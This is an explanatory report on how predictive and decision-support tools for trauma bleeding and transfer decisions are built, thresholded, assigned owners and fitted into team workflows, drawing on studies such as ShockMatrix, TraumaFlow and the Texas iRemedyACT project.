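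The same could happen in trauma. If a hospital has always rushed patients with a certain stab wound into surgery, and most have lived, a model may estimate the next patient's risk of death at 5%. That estimate applies only if the surgeon operates as usual, so she can't use it to judge the risk of waiting.

Adding treatment to the model as an input doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues used a New Zealand heart disease model, built from more than 400,000 people's records, to estimate the five-year risk for a woman who takes blood pressure tablets. The estimate was 11%, and it fell to 8% when they removed the tablets from the inputs. It probably fell because doctors had prescribed the tablets to people who were already at higher risk, so the drop doesn't show that she would be safer without them. Giving blood can look harmful in trauma records for the same reason, since teams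 give most of it to the sickest patients.

An accurate prediction may not tell a surgeon which decision to make, as a tool built at Parkland, a trauma centre in Dallas, shows. *ISTHMUS* (2019) explains that surgeons there must decide whether a patient is stable enough for an operation or needs life-saving care first. The tool, described in *Parkland Trauma Index of Mortality (PTIM)* (2020), estimates the risk of death within 48 hours and updates every hour. A high estimate could mean that surgery would kill the patient or that delaying surgery would. The surgeon may still value the warning, but she has to work out what to do about it.

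*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) comes closer to the question clinicians face. It uses trauma experts' estimates of how the chance of survival falls as treatment is delayed, for each kind of injury, to support decisions about whom to transport first. A patient whose chance of survival would fall sharply with delay can then go ahead of one who has a higher risk of death but would lose little by waiting. The accuracy of the ranking depends on the experts' judgement.

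Better estimates are hard to get. Randomised trials are the most straightforward source because chance decides who gets the treatment, but van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often small and exclude many patients. Developers who use hospital records instead need causal inference, a set of methods for separating the effect of a treatment from the reasons people received it. These methods work only if the records contain those reasons, and some may be missing. For example, a leader may have ordered blood because the patient looked grey, but nobody recorded the patient's colour.

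Until someone produces such estimates for bleeding patients, hospitals should treat most bleeding tools as warnings, and the leader still has to judge whether blood will help.

### Who received treatment and who needed it

A model trained on who received blood predicts who would have received it in the past. If past teams overlooked some patients who needed blood, the model will miss similar patients.

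The clearest trauma evidence concerns tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clots hold. *Nationwide analysis of prehospital tranexamic acid for trauma demonstrates systematic bias* (Almuwallad, Cole and colleagues, 2023) covered 14,974 eligible patients admitted to major trauma centres in England and Wales between 2017 and 2019. Ambulance crews gave the drug to 33% of those under 65 but only 13% of those aged 65 or over. They gave it to 63% of patients with penetrating injuries, such as stab wounds, and to 3% of those who had fallen less than two metres.

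A model trained on these records would learn that an 80-year-old who fell on the stairs almost never gets the drug. If its output were labelled "needs tranexamic acid", it would be wrong about her, and the usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the mistake because the test records would contain the same omissions. A paramedic who treated her anyway would seem to be overriding an accurate tool.

The evidence on women is less settled. In Almuwallad and colleagues' study, a third of women and a fifth of men in shock never received the drug, but sex made no clear difference to prehospital treatment after adjustment for age, injury and other factors. A state-wide study, *Evaluation of the prehospital administration of tranexamic acid for injured patients*, made similar adjustments and found that women's odds of treatment were 25% lower than men's, with a confidence interval that only just excludes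 no difference. *Sex and gender bias in major trauma care* includes a study in which 6.9% of women and 7.4% of men received a massive blood transfusion, a small gap that could partly reflect different injuries.

Trials can show whether such a gap matters. *Patient sex and use of tranexamic acid in liver transplantation* summarises an analysis by Nutbeam and colleagues, who found that 7.3% of injured women and 16.8% of injured men in a British registry had received tranexamic acid. They also analysed trial data from 32,948 patients and found that the drug lowered the risk of death about equally in both sexes. A model trained on the registry would pick up the difference in treatment but not the evidence that women and men benefit about equally.

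There is no perfect substitute for treatment records. Experts can review charts, but the two physicians who did so at Children's National sometimes disagreed. Almuwallad and colleagues counted patients as eligible if they had received a transfusion or an operation to control bleeding within 24 hours, so their study would miss anyone whose bleeding the hospital never recognised. A developer can still check the model separately in older patients, women and people with low falls, and describe its output accurately. For example, the display could say "Teams transfused 35% of similar patients" rather than "35% chance of needing blood", which may be false.

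### The Texas transfer tool

One example of these choices in practice is iRemedyACT, a collaboration to reduce delays in trauma care that the University of Texas at San Antonio announced in May 2024. Its leaders include the biomedical engineer Amina Qutub and the trauma surgeon Brian Eastridge (UTSA, 2024). That July, Qutub told Texas Public Radio (2024) that the team aimed to develop a tool within 16 months, or by about November 2025.

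Eastridge describes the problem in Texas Public Radio's *AI tool aims to cut deadly delays in Texas trauma care*. An ambulance takes an injured person to the nearest hospital, often a rural emergency department with no trauma surgeon on call. The doctor there assesses the patient and decides whether to transfer them. If a transfer is needed, the doctor has to "hospital shop" for a trauma centre that will accept the patient, and find an ambulance. According to state data, up to 80% of the most severely injured patients wait more than two hours for a transfer.

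The tool flags patterns of severe injury, without first trying to identify each injury, and prompts the rural doctor to make the transfer call earlier. The doctor still decides. This is a good decision statement because it makes clear who owns the decision and when it is made, and because the doctor can check the prompt by looking at the patient and discuss it with the trauma surgeon who answers the phone.

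UTSA's project page describes a larger role for the software, which would give live, voice-assisted recommendations based on medical devices, traffic, weather and hospital capacity. A doctor would find it harder to answer for following these recommendations, since she can't check the traffic or another hospital's beds while she is treating someone. The page also describes a separate tool for policymakers, which models how changes to the trauma system would affect patients. Officials have months to decide on such changes, so this decision needs its own statement and owner.

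In August, Wood (2026) described BEACON, an 18-month, $500,000 follow-on project that would test an assistant named Selja for triage and transfer decisions in its first nine months. Selja's developers have trained it on more than a million Texas trauma cases. (The UT System's *UT REAL Health AI Pilot Program Phase I Funds 12 Projects* calls the assistant "Leah" and puts the number of cases at more than 400,000; the two appear to be the same tool.) Qutub compares it to an autopilot that still needs well-trained pilots, and says the team is working out when AI should assist and when a person should decide directly. The team needs to settle this before rural doctors start using the tool.

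Qutub also told Wood that "we're training the AI to think like the doctors". Clinicians on the team have reviewed many cases and responses, which should catch foolish advice. But agreement with trauma surgeons doesn't show that patients do better. The training data also may not suit rural hospitals. Bignami and colleagues report that models built mainly on data from busy trauma centres can perform worse in smaller ones. Selja's data come from across Texas, which should help, although they include cases from seven university trauma centres.

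The developers' published claims are still expectations. Eastridge thinks doctors could make the transfer decision in five to ten minutes, compared with 15 to 30 under the current standard. He told Texas Public Radio, "We suspect there would be a significant survival benefit." Neither that report nor Wood's gives a measured reduction in delay or deaths.

Even if the tool works as Eastridge hopes, it would save five to 25 minutes of a wait that often exceeds two hours. Most of the remaining delay probably comes from finding a hospital and an ambulance, which a prompt to the doctor can't provide. ASPR (2026), the US health preparedness agency, announced grants on 30 September for projects that address those causes. One will build a shared dashboard of medical capacity, and another will set up a regional transfer pathway in a remote part of Arizona. Texas might gain more from its tool by also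 making it easier for trauma centres to accept patients.

Eastridge said the team planned to launch a statewide pilot in autumn 2026. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a launch, though the pilot may have started unannounced. Rural hospitals may adopt AI tools before the pilot has results. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that a $50 billion federal programme is set to bring many AI tools to rural America, despite little evidence that they improve access to care or patients' health.

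### Setting the alert threshold

Someone has to decide how high a model's risk estimate must be before the tool issues an alert. In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 trauma patients in a year, of whom 80 need treatment for haemorrhage, and is choosing between two thresholds for the same model.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 65% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
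| True alerts | 68 | 52 |
| Missed patients | 12 | 28 |
| False alerts | 184 | 46 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 27% | 53% |

With the lower threshold, the tool catches 16 more bleeding patients but raises 138 more false alerts, about nine for each extra patient caught. The lower threshold is therefore better if missing a bleeding patient is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alert.

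The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a miss causes harm M, a false alert causes harm F and the patient's risk is p, then the average harm is p × M from not alerting and (1 − p) × F from alerting. The tool should alert when not alerting would cause more harm, which is when p is above F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, the threshold should be 10%. The rule works only if the model is well calibrated.

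M is hard to estimate because it should count only harm that the team wouldn't have prevented without the tool. If leaders would have recognised ten of the 16 extra patients unaided, the lower threshold adds 138 false alerts to catch the other six, or 23 per patient. False alerts can also become more harmful as they accumulate. The lower threshold produces about five alerts a week, nearly three-quarters of them wrong, and leaders who learn to ignore them may ignore some of the 68 correct ones.

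The same trade-off occurs in real tools. In testing, the Parkland model had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 93.6%, but only 32.5% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 52 of the 63 half-day periods that came shortly before a death, and about 108 periods that did not.

### Who should choose

The developer can calculate the consequences of each alert threshold but shouldn't choose which one to use. It doesn't know how much blood the hospital keeps or how quickly more can arrive, and it has no special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed haemorrhage. A vendor also has commercial reasons to prefer the threshold that makes its product look best.

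Team leaders know their patients, but they can't set the alert threshold during a resuscitation. If each leader chose a different threshold in advance, the same alert would mean different things on different shifts, and nurses and blood bank staff wouldn't know how seriously to take it.

The trauma director should choose the alert threshold for the whole hospital after hearing from team leaders, nurses, the blood bank and former patients. All of them should see the counts in the table above, because "12 missed patients or 28" is easier to argue about than "85% sensitivity or 65%". The director should record the reasons for the choice and set a date to review it.

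One hospital can reasonably use two thresholds for the same model. Preparing the blood bank unnecessarily does little harm, so a lower threshold may suit that alert. A massive transfusion exposes the patient to more risk, so a higher threshold may be better for an alert that recommends one. For a transfer tool, the region's hospitals should agree on a threshold, because missed cases harm the rural hospital's patients while the trauma centre receives most of the unnecessary transfers.

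If each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, two similar patients in neighbouring cities may get different warnings, and a small hospital may have no one who can question the developer's figures. A national body could help by publishing a recommended range, but someone at the hospital should still sign off on the threshold in use.

Signing matters most when the tool gives no alert. At the higher threshold, the hospital knows in advance that the tool will miss about 28 bleeding patients a year. If one of them dies, the leader shouldn't have to explain the death alone. The trauma director should also explain why the hospital accepted that number of misses.

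Each part of the system needs one named owner, even if others give advice. Wood reports that Selja AI, a company spun out of the university, will oversee the Texas tool's performance. Its chief executive, Sambit Panda, is also a researcher on the BEACON team. The company knows the model best, but hospitals should check the model's results themselves because the company has an interest in good results. The table assigns owners for a hospital like the motorcyclist's but does not cover their legal duties.

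| Part | Owner | What the owner decides | What the owner explains if a patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A named senior person at the developer | Which data to train on, what the model predicts and for which patients it is suitable | Why the estimate was wrong, and whether the developer knew it could be |
| Threshold | The hospital's trauma director, or a regional trauma director for a transfer tool | How many misses and false alerts to accept, and for which action | Why the tool stayed silent, or raised so many false alerts that staff ignored it |
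| Installation | The hospital's clinical information lead | Which data feeds and screens to connect, who gets training and when to switch the tool off | Why a reading was missing or late, and who knew about the fault |
| Bedside decision | The treating clinician named in the decision statement | Whether to treat, wait or transfer | What she knew about the patient, what the tool displayed and why she followed or rejected it |

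## Fitting the tool into the work of the trauma team

The motorcyclist's hospital has now written its decision statement, chosen an alert threshold and named an owner for each part of the system. Somebody still has to enter his pulse, blood pressure and injuries into the software, and the leader has to see the estimate within her five minutes. If these jobs fall to people who are already busy, the estimate may come late, be wrong because of a typing error or reach someone other than the leader. She will then have to answer for a decision she had little chance to make well.

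A hospital can prevent much of this by studying the team's work before anyone designs a screen. Observers watch real cases, map the tasks and the information, and identify when the leader commits to a plan. The hospital then decides who enters the data, which screen shows the output and what the team does when the tool fails.

### Watching real cases

Buchanan and Perkins did early work on a planned AI-equipped alert system in London. According to their abstract in *London Trauma Conference 2024*, they observed London's air ambulance, the London Ambulance Service and the trauma teams at King's College Hospital and the Royal London Hospital. They also audited past cases to see which facts had reached the hospital before the patient, and held workshops with trauma consultants, surgeons and intensive care doctors to guide the interface design.

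They analysed the setting using SEIPS, a systems-engineering framework for patient safety. It treats care as the product of a work system made up of people, their tasks, their tools, the organisation and the physical surroundings. The analyst examines how each part affects the others. For example, a touchscreen that works well in an office may be useless to a paramedic kneeling in the rain with bloody gloves. Buchanan and Perkins found physical barriers of this kind to using electronic devices, as well as concerns that AI predictions would affect professional autonomy.

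In an audit of London's pre-alerts, 93.8% included the mechanism of injury and 86.6% mentioned whether there was a head injury. Vital signs, ultrasound findings and the volume of fluid given each appeared in fewer than half. The abstract doesn't give the number of cases, so these percentages are a rough guide, but a tool that ran on these pre-alerts would have to work with similarly incomplete data.

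A hospital repeating the exercise could start by making a timeline of each case it observes, including some at night, when the team may be smaller. The timeline for the motorcyclist, an invented case, might look like this.

| Minutes from arrival | What becomes known | Who knows first | How it reaches the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Motorcycle crash, suspected broken pelvis | Ambulance crew | A nurse takes the call and writes on a whiteboard |
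| 0 | Systolic pressure fell briefly to 85 on the way | Paramedic | Spoken handover, if she hears it |
| 2 | Pulse 118, systolic pressure 104 | Nurse at the monitor | The monitor, which she can see |
| 3 | Fluid in the abdomen | Doctor holding the ultrasound probe | He calls it out |
| 5 | Time to decide about blood | Leader | |
| 20 | Clotting test result | Laboratory | A computer outside the room |

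The hospital can tell from this timeline which tools are possible. A model that needs the ultrasound result can't run before minute 3, which leaves the leader two minutes to read the estimate and act. The brief fall in blood pressure may be the most important fact, and the leader will learn of it only if she hears a paramedic in a noisy room.

Observers should also note when the leader decides, because it may be earlier than she thinks. If she asks for blood as soon as she hears the pre-alert, a recommendation at minute 4 comes after the decision. She can still cancel the request, but once she has committed to a plan she may be slower to see what is wrong with it.

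### Finding the moment when the data are ready

Ambulance crews make some of their decisions before they have much information. Bakidou and colleagues, in *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage*, studied where a prediction could fit into a Swedish ambulance call. Their model, OSISP, uses 13 inputs to predict whether an adult is severely injured. In a seven-hour workshop, three ambulance clinicians, two ambulance doctors, a trauma surgeon and two industry representatives mapped a call in six phases, from the alarm to the hospital handover. For each phase, they listed the tools, the available data and what could go wrong. Three of the eight participants also co-wrote the paper.

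They judged that six of the 13 inputs could be available when the call comes in. The other seven, including blood pressure, breathing rate and the location of the injuries, become available only when the crew examines the patient, so a complete prediction is possible just before the crew chooses a destination. An earlier prediction might help the crew prepare, but it would rely on alarm information that may be wrong, and the current model can't run if certain inputs are unknown.

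Participants liked the idea of software that runs in the background, alerts them when its prediction changes and lets them silence unimportant alerts. They expected it to help most in borderline cases, such as an older person who has fallen at home. One said, "if it thinks the same as me, then it's just driving". Using a second opinion this way is understandable, but it gives no protection when the crew and the software make the same mistake. Liu and Wu's experiment also had this gap.

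Bakidou and colleagues used the workshop and a literature review to redesign a tablet page, which they drew in PowerPoint. Six users had given an earlier prototype high scores for usability, but the researchers did not test the new page with anyone, so it is unknown whether crews can use it at a roadside, whether it changes where they take patients or whether those patients do better. The clinicians in the workshop had at least eight years of ambulance experience. The researchers warn that novices may take longer over the page than over a checklist, and that the extra complexity could lead them to over-rely on the prediction.

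Hospitals have a better opportunity to use decision support, because the team leader often has some spare time between the pre-alert and the patient's arrival. In France this gap is usually between 10 and 60 minutes, with a median of 30. *Pilot deployment of a machine-learning enhanced prediction of need for hemorrhage resuscitation* (Gauss, Moyer and colleagues, 2024, *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*) describes the ShockMatrix study, which made use of this time.

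They first trained a model on 28,614 patients from a French registry who met the inclusion criteria. It predicts whether a patient will need treatment for severe bleeding, which they defined as a transfusion in the resuscitation room, at least four units of blood within six hours, a procedure to stop bleeding within six hours, or death from bleeding within 24 hours. The model uses nine facts that an ambulance crew can supply, such as the lowest blood pressure, the highest heart rate and whether the pelvis is obviously injured. If a measurement is missing, the software fills in the average and records that it was missing, since the absence can be informative. For example, a crew may have had no time to measure haemoglobin because the patient was so ill.

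In the pilot, trauma leaders entered the nine facts into a smartphone app before the patient arrived and marked any they didn't know. They then gave their own yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence in it. Entering the data took less than two minutes. The 23 clinicians who took part reported 87% overall satisfaction, and 91% found the app user-friendly. The paper reports no disruption to their workflow.

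The survey leaves out 31 of the 54 clinicians the investigators approached, some of whom may not have taken part because they found the app too much trouble. The app also hid the model's prediction from users, partly for legal reasons and partly because the investigators thought it was too early to show one. The finding of "no disruption" therefore applies only to typing in nine facts, not to reading an estimate, disagreeing with it or explaining it to the rest of the team.

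The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many patients the pilot included. According to the abstract, leaders used the app for 139 of 391 eligible patients, or 38.5%, but 139 of 391 is 35.5%. The results section gives 361 eligible patients, which does produce 38.5%, so 391 is probably a misprint. The limitations section gives 45%, which fits neither total. The abstract and the methods also differ on which months the pilot covered and whether it had four centres or five. Whichever percentage is right, the pilot missed more than half of the eligible patients. If leaders skipped the app when they were busiest, the pilot missed the cases that would have most severely tested how well the app fits into the team's work.

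The pilot compared the hidden predictions with the leaders' own. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | Model | Trauma leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding patients identified, out of 22 | 11 (50%) | 14 (64%) |
| Bleeding patients missed | 11 | 8 |
| False alarms among the other 117 patients | 17 | 24 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 39% | 37% |

The model missed three more bleeding patients than the leaders and raised seven fewer false alarms. With only 22 bleeding patients, chance could explain the difference in misses, and Gauss and colleagues say the pilot was too small to judge performance. They also suspect the leaders were keen to show how well they could do against the model. Still, the model did much worse than it had on registry data. Its F4 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises misses far more than false alarms, fell from 0.76 to 0.49. Penetrating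 injuries were about twice as common in the pilot as in the registry, and the investigators retrained the model afterwards.

The pilot's most useful finding for accountability may be that leaders can record their own judgement before they see any advice. Liu and Wu's reminders depended on this step. It had seemed impractical in a trauma room, but it may be practical when the pre-alert comes early enough.

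A London hospital would need to change what crews report before installing the app. The four inputs with the most influence on the model were the lowest systolic pressure, a haemoglobin reading from a drop of blood, the volume of fluid given and the highest heart rate. London's alerts included vital signs and fluid volumes less than half the time, so the software would often fill in averages.

### A workflow engine that follows the resuscitation

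Once the patient is in the room, a tool has to keep up with several people working at once. TraumaFlow, a tablet program developed in Leipzig, does this with a workflow engine, software that tracks which steps people have completed and which are due.

In *TraumaFlow* (Neumann, Vogel and colleagues, 2024), a medical expert turned the German guideline on severe injuries into a detailed flowchart that follows the order of the primary survey, starting with critical bleeding. Senior trauma doctors reviewed and agreed on the flowchart. The developers then rewrote it in a notation that the tool's engine can run, with separate tables for complicated decisions such as whether to give tranexamic acid.

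For the motorcyclist, the user would start by entering his sex, the type of accident and when it happened. The left side of the screen lists the tasks now due, coloured by priority. The right side gives the details and options for the selected task, and the user's answer determines what comes next. If the motorcyclist goes into shock, the user can open a shock pathway at any point. It runs alongside the main one and uses the data already in the system.

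At the end of each stage, the program prompts the user to reassess the earlier ones, because a patient who was breathing well five minutes ago may not be now. A back button reopens the previous task. The engine logs every task and decision, timed to the second, and produces a partly completed record at the end. Because TraumaFlow is rule-based, the user can trace a recommendation back through the flowchart, although few leaders would have time during a resuscitation.

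Neumann and colleagues tested TraumaFlow on 11 final-year medical students and three residents, who each led two simulated cases, the first unaided and the second with the program. Their average score for essential steps rose from 6.6 to 11.6 out of 12. All 14 followed the standard order and gave tranexamic acid when they used the program, whereas only five had followed the order without it and nobody had given the drug. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone used TraumaFlow second. The score also counted steps that the program prompts people to take.

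In the simulations, users' wrong entries also led to incorrect recommendations about four times in every ten sessions. Eleven of the program's recommendations surprised users, and two of those were wrong. Even so, 92% of participants said they felt more confident with the program's support.

### TraumaFlow with real patients

*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) then tested TraumaFlow at a major trauma centre. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 18 residents, trained by video, used it in 30 cases and completed the usual paper record afterwards. The researchers compared the tablet records with those paper records and with the records of 30 earlier patients treated without TraumaFlow. They measured workload in ten further cases without it.

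| | With TraumaFlow | Paper record of the same cases | Earlier cases, paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items completed, out of 25 | 20.5 (82%) | 18.4 (74%) | 18.6 (74%) |
| Items left blank | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Records were more complete with TraumaFlow than on paper. Earlier paper records, made when residents documented each case only once, were no more complete, which suggests that the difference didn't arise because residents rushed the paper version after already documenting the case on the tablet. The TraumaFlow records weren't necessarily accurate, though. The tablet and paper versions contradicted each other in 17 places, including the volume of fluid given and the patient's level of consciousness. At least one version must have been wrong each time, but the study doesn't establish which.

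Guideline adherence is harder to judge. Bruckelt attended cases when she could get there at short notice and noted 74 recommendations for things the team had not yet done. The team carried out 37% of them, most often putting in two intravenous lines, checking whether the patient's tetanus vaccination was up to date and doing a full physical examination. The researchers considered another 16% inappropriate, such as immobilising the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. The remaining 47% were neither carried out nor discussed.

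Bruckelt and colleagues write that the team might otherwise have overlooked the steps in the 37%. The team might instead have done them a minute later. One observer, who knew the team was using TraumaFlow, made these judgements, and there is no matching count from cases without it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether teams followed the guideline more closely than before.

The prompt that teams most often did not act on was for tranexamic acid, in ten patients who may have needed it. In the simulator, every participant who used TraumaFlow had given the drug, but the person holding the tablet was in charge and the other two people in the room were actors. On the ward, a resident with a tablet had to get the attention of a whole team. The teams may also have had good reasons for not giving the drug, since many of the patients were not badly hurt. Of the 21 patients whose injuries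 the researchers could score, only five reached 16 on the Injury Severity Score, a common cut-off for major trauma. Without a record of the teams' reasons, a reviewer can't tell whether a team had good reason to refuse a prompt or never heard it.

TraumaFlow did not measurably change mental load. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, residents averaged 35.0 with the program and 34.7 without it. The comparison group had only ten cases, so the study could easily have missed a difference of about ten points in either direction. Some doctors said the detailed documentation and frequent prompts added effort. Ten of the 18 used the program only once, so they had little chance to get quicker at it.

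### Tools that doctors stop opening

Doctors can become less likely to use a tool as their shift goes on, even when its output is sound. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The four-week study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift.

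If the odds fell at that rate all shift, a doctor with an even chance of opening SHAKED at the start would have about a 7% chance eight hours later. Yesil attributes the decline within a shift to fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also have been more crowded later in the shift, or doctors may already have seen several similar patients. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't explain the decline over four weeks, unless doctors were working longer hours by the end. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the software wasn't worth the trouble. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so using it had no obvious benefit. Doctors did use it selectively, with odds about three times as high for radiology consultations.

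These were general emergency patients, but an injured person who arrives at five in the morning may also be treated by a leader who has been working for ten hours. A hospital should check how often staff use its tool at each hour of the shift. It should also tell leaders whether they are expected to use the tool or merely allowed to. Otherwise, if a patient dies during a hard night, reviewers may judge the leader negligent for not opening an optional tool.

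### Who enters the data and who reads the screen

Suppose a nurse types the motorcyclist's systolic pressure as 140 instead of 104. His Shock Index drops from 1.13 to 0.84 and the warning disappears. The leader is watching the patient and has no way to notice the error, so she sees a low risk and waits.

The tool can take pulse and blood pressure directly from the monitor, although a loose cuff can still give a false reading. One named person should enter the findings that no machine records, such as an unstable pelvis, and read the most important entries aloud. The screen should also repeat a few key values beside the estimate, so that the leader has a chance of spotting a wrong one, such as the "140". In the ShockMatrix pilot, the leaders entered the data themselves and so knew what the model had received. A leader can spare two minutes to enter data before the patient arrives, but probably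 not afterwards.

Where the output appears also affects who makes the decision. In Leipzig, a resident held the tablet that displayed TraumaFlow's recommendations. If the resident isn't leading the team, the leader learns only of the recommendations the resident chooses to pass on. A resident may keep quiet out of reluctance to contradict a senior surgeon, or because the advice seems silly, and so make part of the decision without the leader's knowledge. The log would still contain the recommendation, and an investigator could easily conclude that the leader had ignored it.

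Putting results on more screens has benefits. The Royal London Hospital used to have one machine for a rapid blood-clotting test, in the recovery area near its operating theatres. In 2023 it installed seven in critical areas and made the results visible on any desktop computer in the hospital trust. Body, Baldini and colleagues report in *London Trauma Conference 2024* that the share of patients with suspected major bleeding who got the test rose from 43.1% to 77.8%, and the time from arrival to the test fell by 38 minutes. Having a machine nearby may have mattered more than the network, but the audit can't separate their effects.

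When more people can see a result, however, each of them can more easily assume that someone else is acting on it. The hospital can reduce this risk with a rule that whoever sees a recommendation or an urgent result first tells the leader directly, and she repeats it back with her decision. The tool's output should always appear on the same screen, where she can see it from the foot of the bed.

### When the tool is late or stops working

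A late recommendation can be worse than none. If the advice to activate the massive haemorrhage protocol appears at minute 8, the leader has already decided and is busy with something else. She may reopen a sound decision or miss the message. The hospital should set a time limit for each output, based on the decision statement, after which the screen marks the advice as late. The log should record both the advice and when it appeared. Without the time, it would look as if the leader had rejected advice she didn't yet have.

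A complete failure is easier to handle if people notice it. The screen should clearly show that no estimate is available. If it still shows the last figure, the leader may mistake a ten-minute-old risk estimate of 8% for a current one. Someone other than the leader, perhaps the nurse who enters the data, should be responsible for announcing the failure and calling technical support.

The team then needs another method that it already knows. A simple rule on a card will do, such as the ABC score or the Red Flag alert. Hamada, Rosa and colleagues (2018) derived the alert from 3,675 French patients, of whom 18% had severe bleeding, in *Development and validation of a pre-hospital “Red Flag” alert*. It uses five findings from before arrival: a Shock Index of at least 1, a mean arterial pressure of 70 or less, a haemoglobin level of 13 grams per decilitre or less, an unstable pelvis and a breathing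 tube. A combination of these triggers the alert. The motorcyclist has a high enough Shock Index and, if the crew is right about his pelvis, probably an unstable pelvis too. The team can work this out without a computer, but the crew has to report the findings, and London's audit suggests that they often won't.

Paper records can also serve as a backup, as they did in Leipzig. But keeping two records of every case takes time, and the two can contradict each other, as they did 17 times there. The hospital should decide in advance which record counts if they differ.

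Teams should also practise for the tool failing. An instructor can switch it off halfway through a simulated case, without warning, and time how long the team takes to notice. If the leader can't decide whether to give blood until the screen comes back, she needs more practice without the tool before the hospital relies on her to question the tool's advice.

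## What advice to show and when to show it

What a tool displays affects how easily a leader can question it. At minute 3, when the ultrasound has just shown fluid in the motorcyclist's abdomen, the screen could show the leader any of four outputs.

| Output | What the screen might display | What the leader has to do | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | Pulse 118 and rising; systolic pressure 104, lowest 85; fluid in abdomen | Work out what the findings mean and what to do | It can leave out a finding that nobody has measured, or highlight an unimportant one |
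| Risk estimate | 35% chance of a massive transfusion | Decide whether 35% is high enough to act on | It looks precise, and may describe who received blood rather than who needed it |
| Recommendation | Activate the massive haemorrhage protocol | Agree or disagree | A borderline case looks the same as an obvious one |
| Recommendation with reasons | Activate the protocol: low pressure, fluid in abdomen | Check the reasons against the patient | The reasons can be true and the conclusion still wrong |

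An information synthesis organises the findings without saying what to do, so the leader makes the whole decision. With a recommendation, the trauma director has already made part of the decision by choosing, months earlier, the alert threshold that the estimated risk must pass before the recommendation appears. If that threshold is 10%, the leader sees the same recommendation for a patient with an 11% risk as for one with a 90% risk.

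Organised findings reflect a designer's choices, and some displays come close to giving advice. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of decision support for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), describes a screen that summarised how often clinicians had chosen each treatment for similar patients, but not how those patients fared. The researchers accept that showing the most common treatment could count as a recommendation. An accurate label such as "Teams transfused 35% of similar patients" could count as one too, and it also omits how the patients fared.

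Reasons such as "low pressure, fluid in abdomen" tell the leader which findings raised the estimate, but not whether blood would help.

### What trauma physicians asked for

Mastrianni and colleagues started by emailing a survey to 79 physicians at Children's National, asking what they wanted a system that advises on blood transfusion to display. Nineteen replied, 17 from emergency medicine and two from surgery. Seventeen of the 19 wanted to see the recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 wanted the patient information the model had used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed, and only three wanted to know how its developers had built it.

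This complicates accountability, which depends partly on knowing where the tool performs badly. But the survey asked what physicians would consider when they received the advice. They may reasonably prefer to learn about the model's weaknesses when they are trained to use it rather than while treating a bleeding child.

The researchers then interviewed nine emergency physicians for 30 minutes each, asked them to sketch a display and showed them mock-ups. The physicians wanted an uncluttered screen that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time. Some found a risk level hard to use by itself. Shown the words "medium risk", one asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" The physicians also wanted to be free to ignore a recommendation they thought was wrong.

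The researchers used these answers to design two displays. One was an information synthesis that filled in as findings arrived. The other showed the same findings plus a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of two treatments, blood transfusion and brain surgery. The experiment that followed can't separate the effects of the estimate and the recommendation because they always appeared together.

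### The experiment

Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems took part online: 20 from surgery (16 of them residents), 10 from emergency medicine and 5 from critical care. Each worked through 12 short cases (vignettes) based on real injured children. A voice took about 90 seconds to read out the ambulance report and then the examination findings, while a clock counted down. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to say which life-saving interventions the child needed.

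Each participant saw three vignettes with no AI support, three with the information synthesis, and six with information and recommendations. The researchers excluded one participant whose videos had failed. The other 34 each made two decisions that counted (blood and brain surgery) in each of the 12 vignettes, for a total of 816 decisions.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real AI, so that each participant would get nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, an accuracy of 75%. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. They also picked difficult cases. For blood transfusions, the correct answer was the one two physicians agreed on after reviewing the chart. For brain surgery, it was whether the child had received the operation, which isn't quite the same as whether the child needed it.

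The percentages below come from Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, and the odds ratios from the paper.

| Support | Decisions | Correct | Odds ratio against no support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 55.8% | |
| Information synthesis | 204 | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 408 | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

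With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were 1.8 times as high as with no support. The share of correct decisions rose by less than nine percentage points. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.4, but the researchers' figure is higher because their statistical model allows for differences between cases and clinicians. The benefit was larger for borderline decisions, where the odds were 2.23 times as high.

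Information alone had no detectable benefit, but the interval is wide enough that it could have cut the odds of a correct decision by a fifth or nearly doubled them. The two displays did not differ significantly either. The odds ratio was 1.44 in favour of recommendations, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14. The experiment was too small to show whether the displays work equally well, since the data would also fit recommendations doubling the odds of a correct decision compared with information alone.

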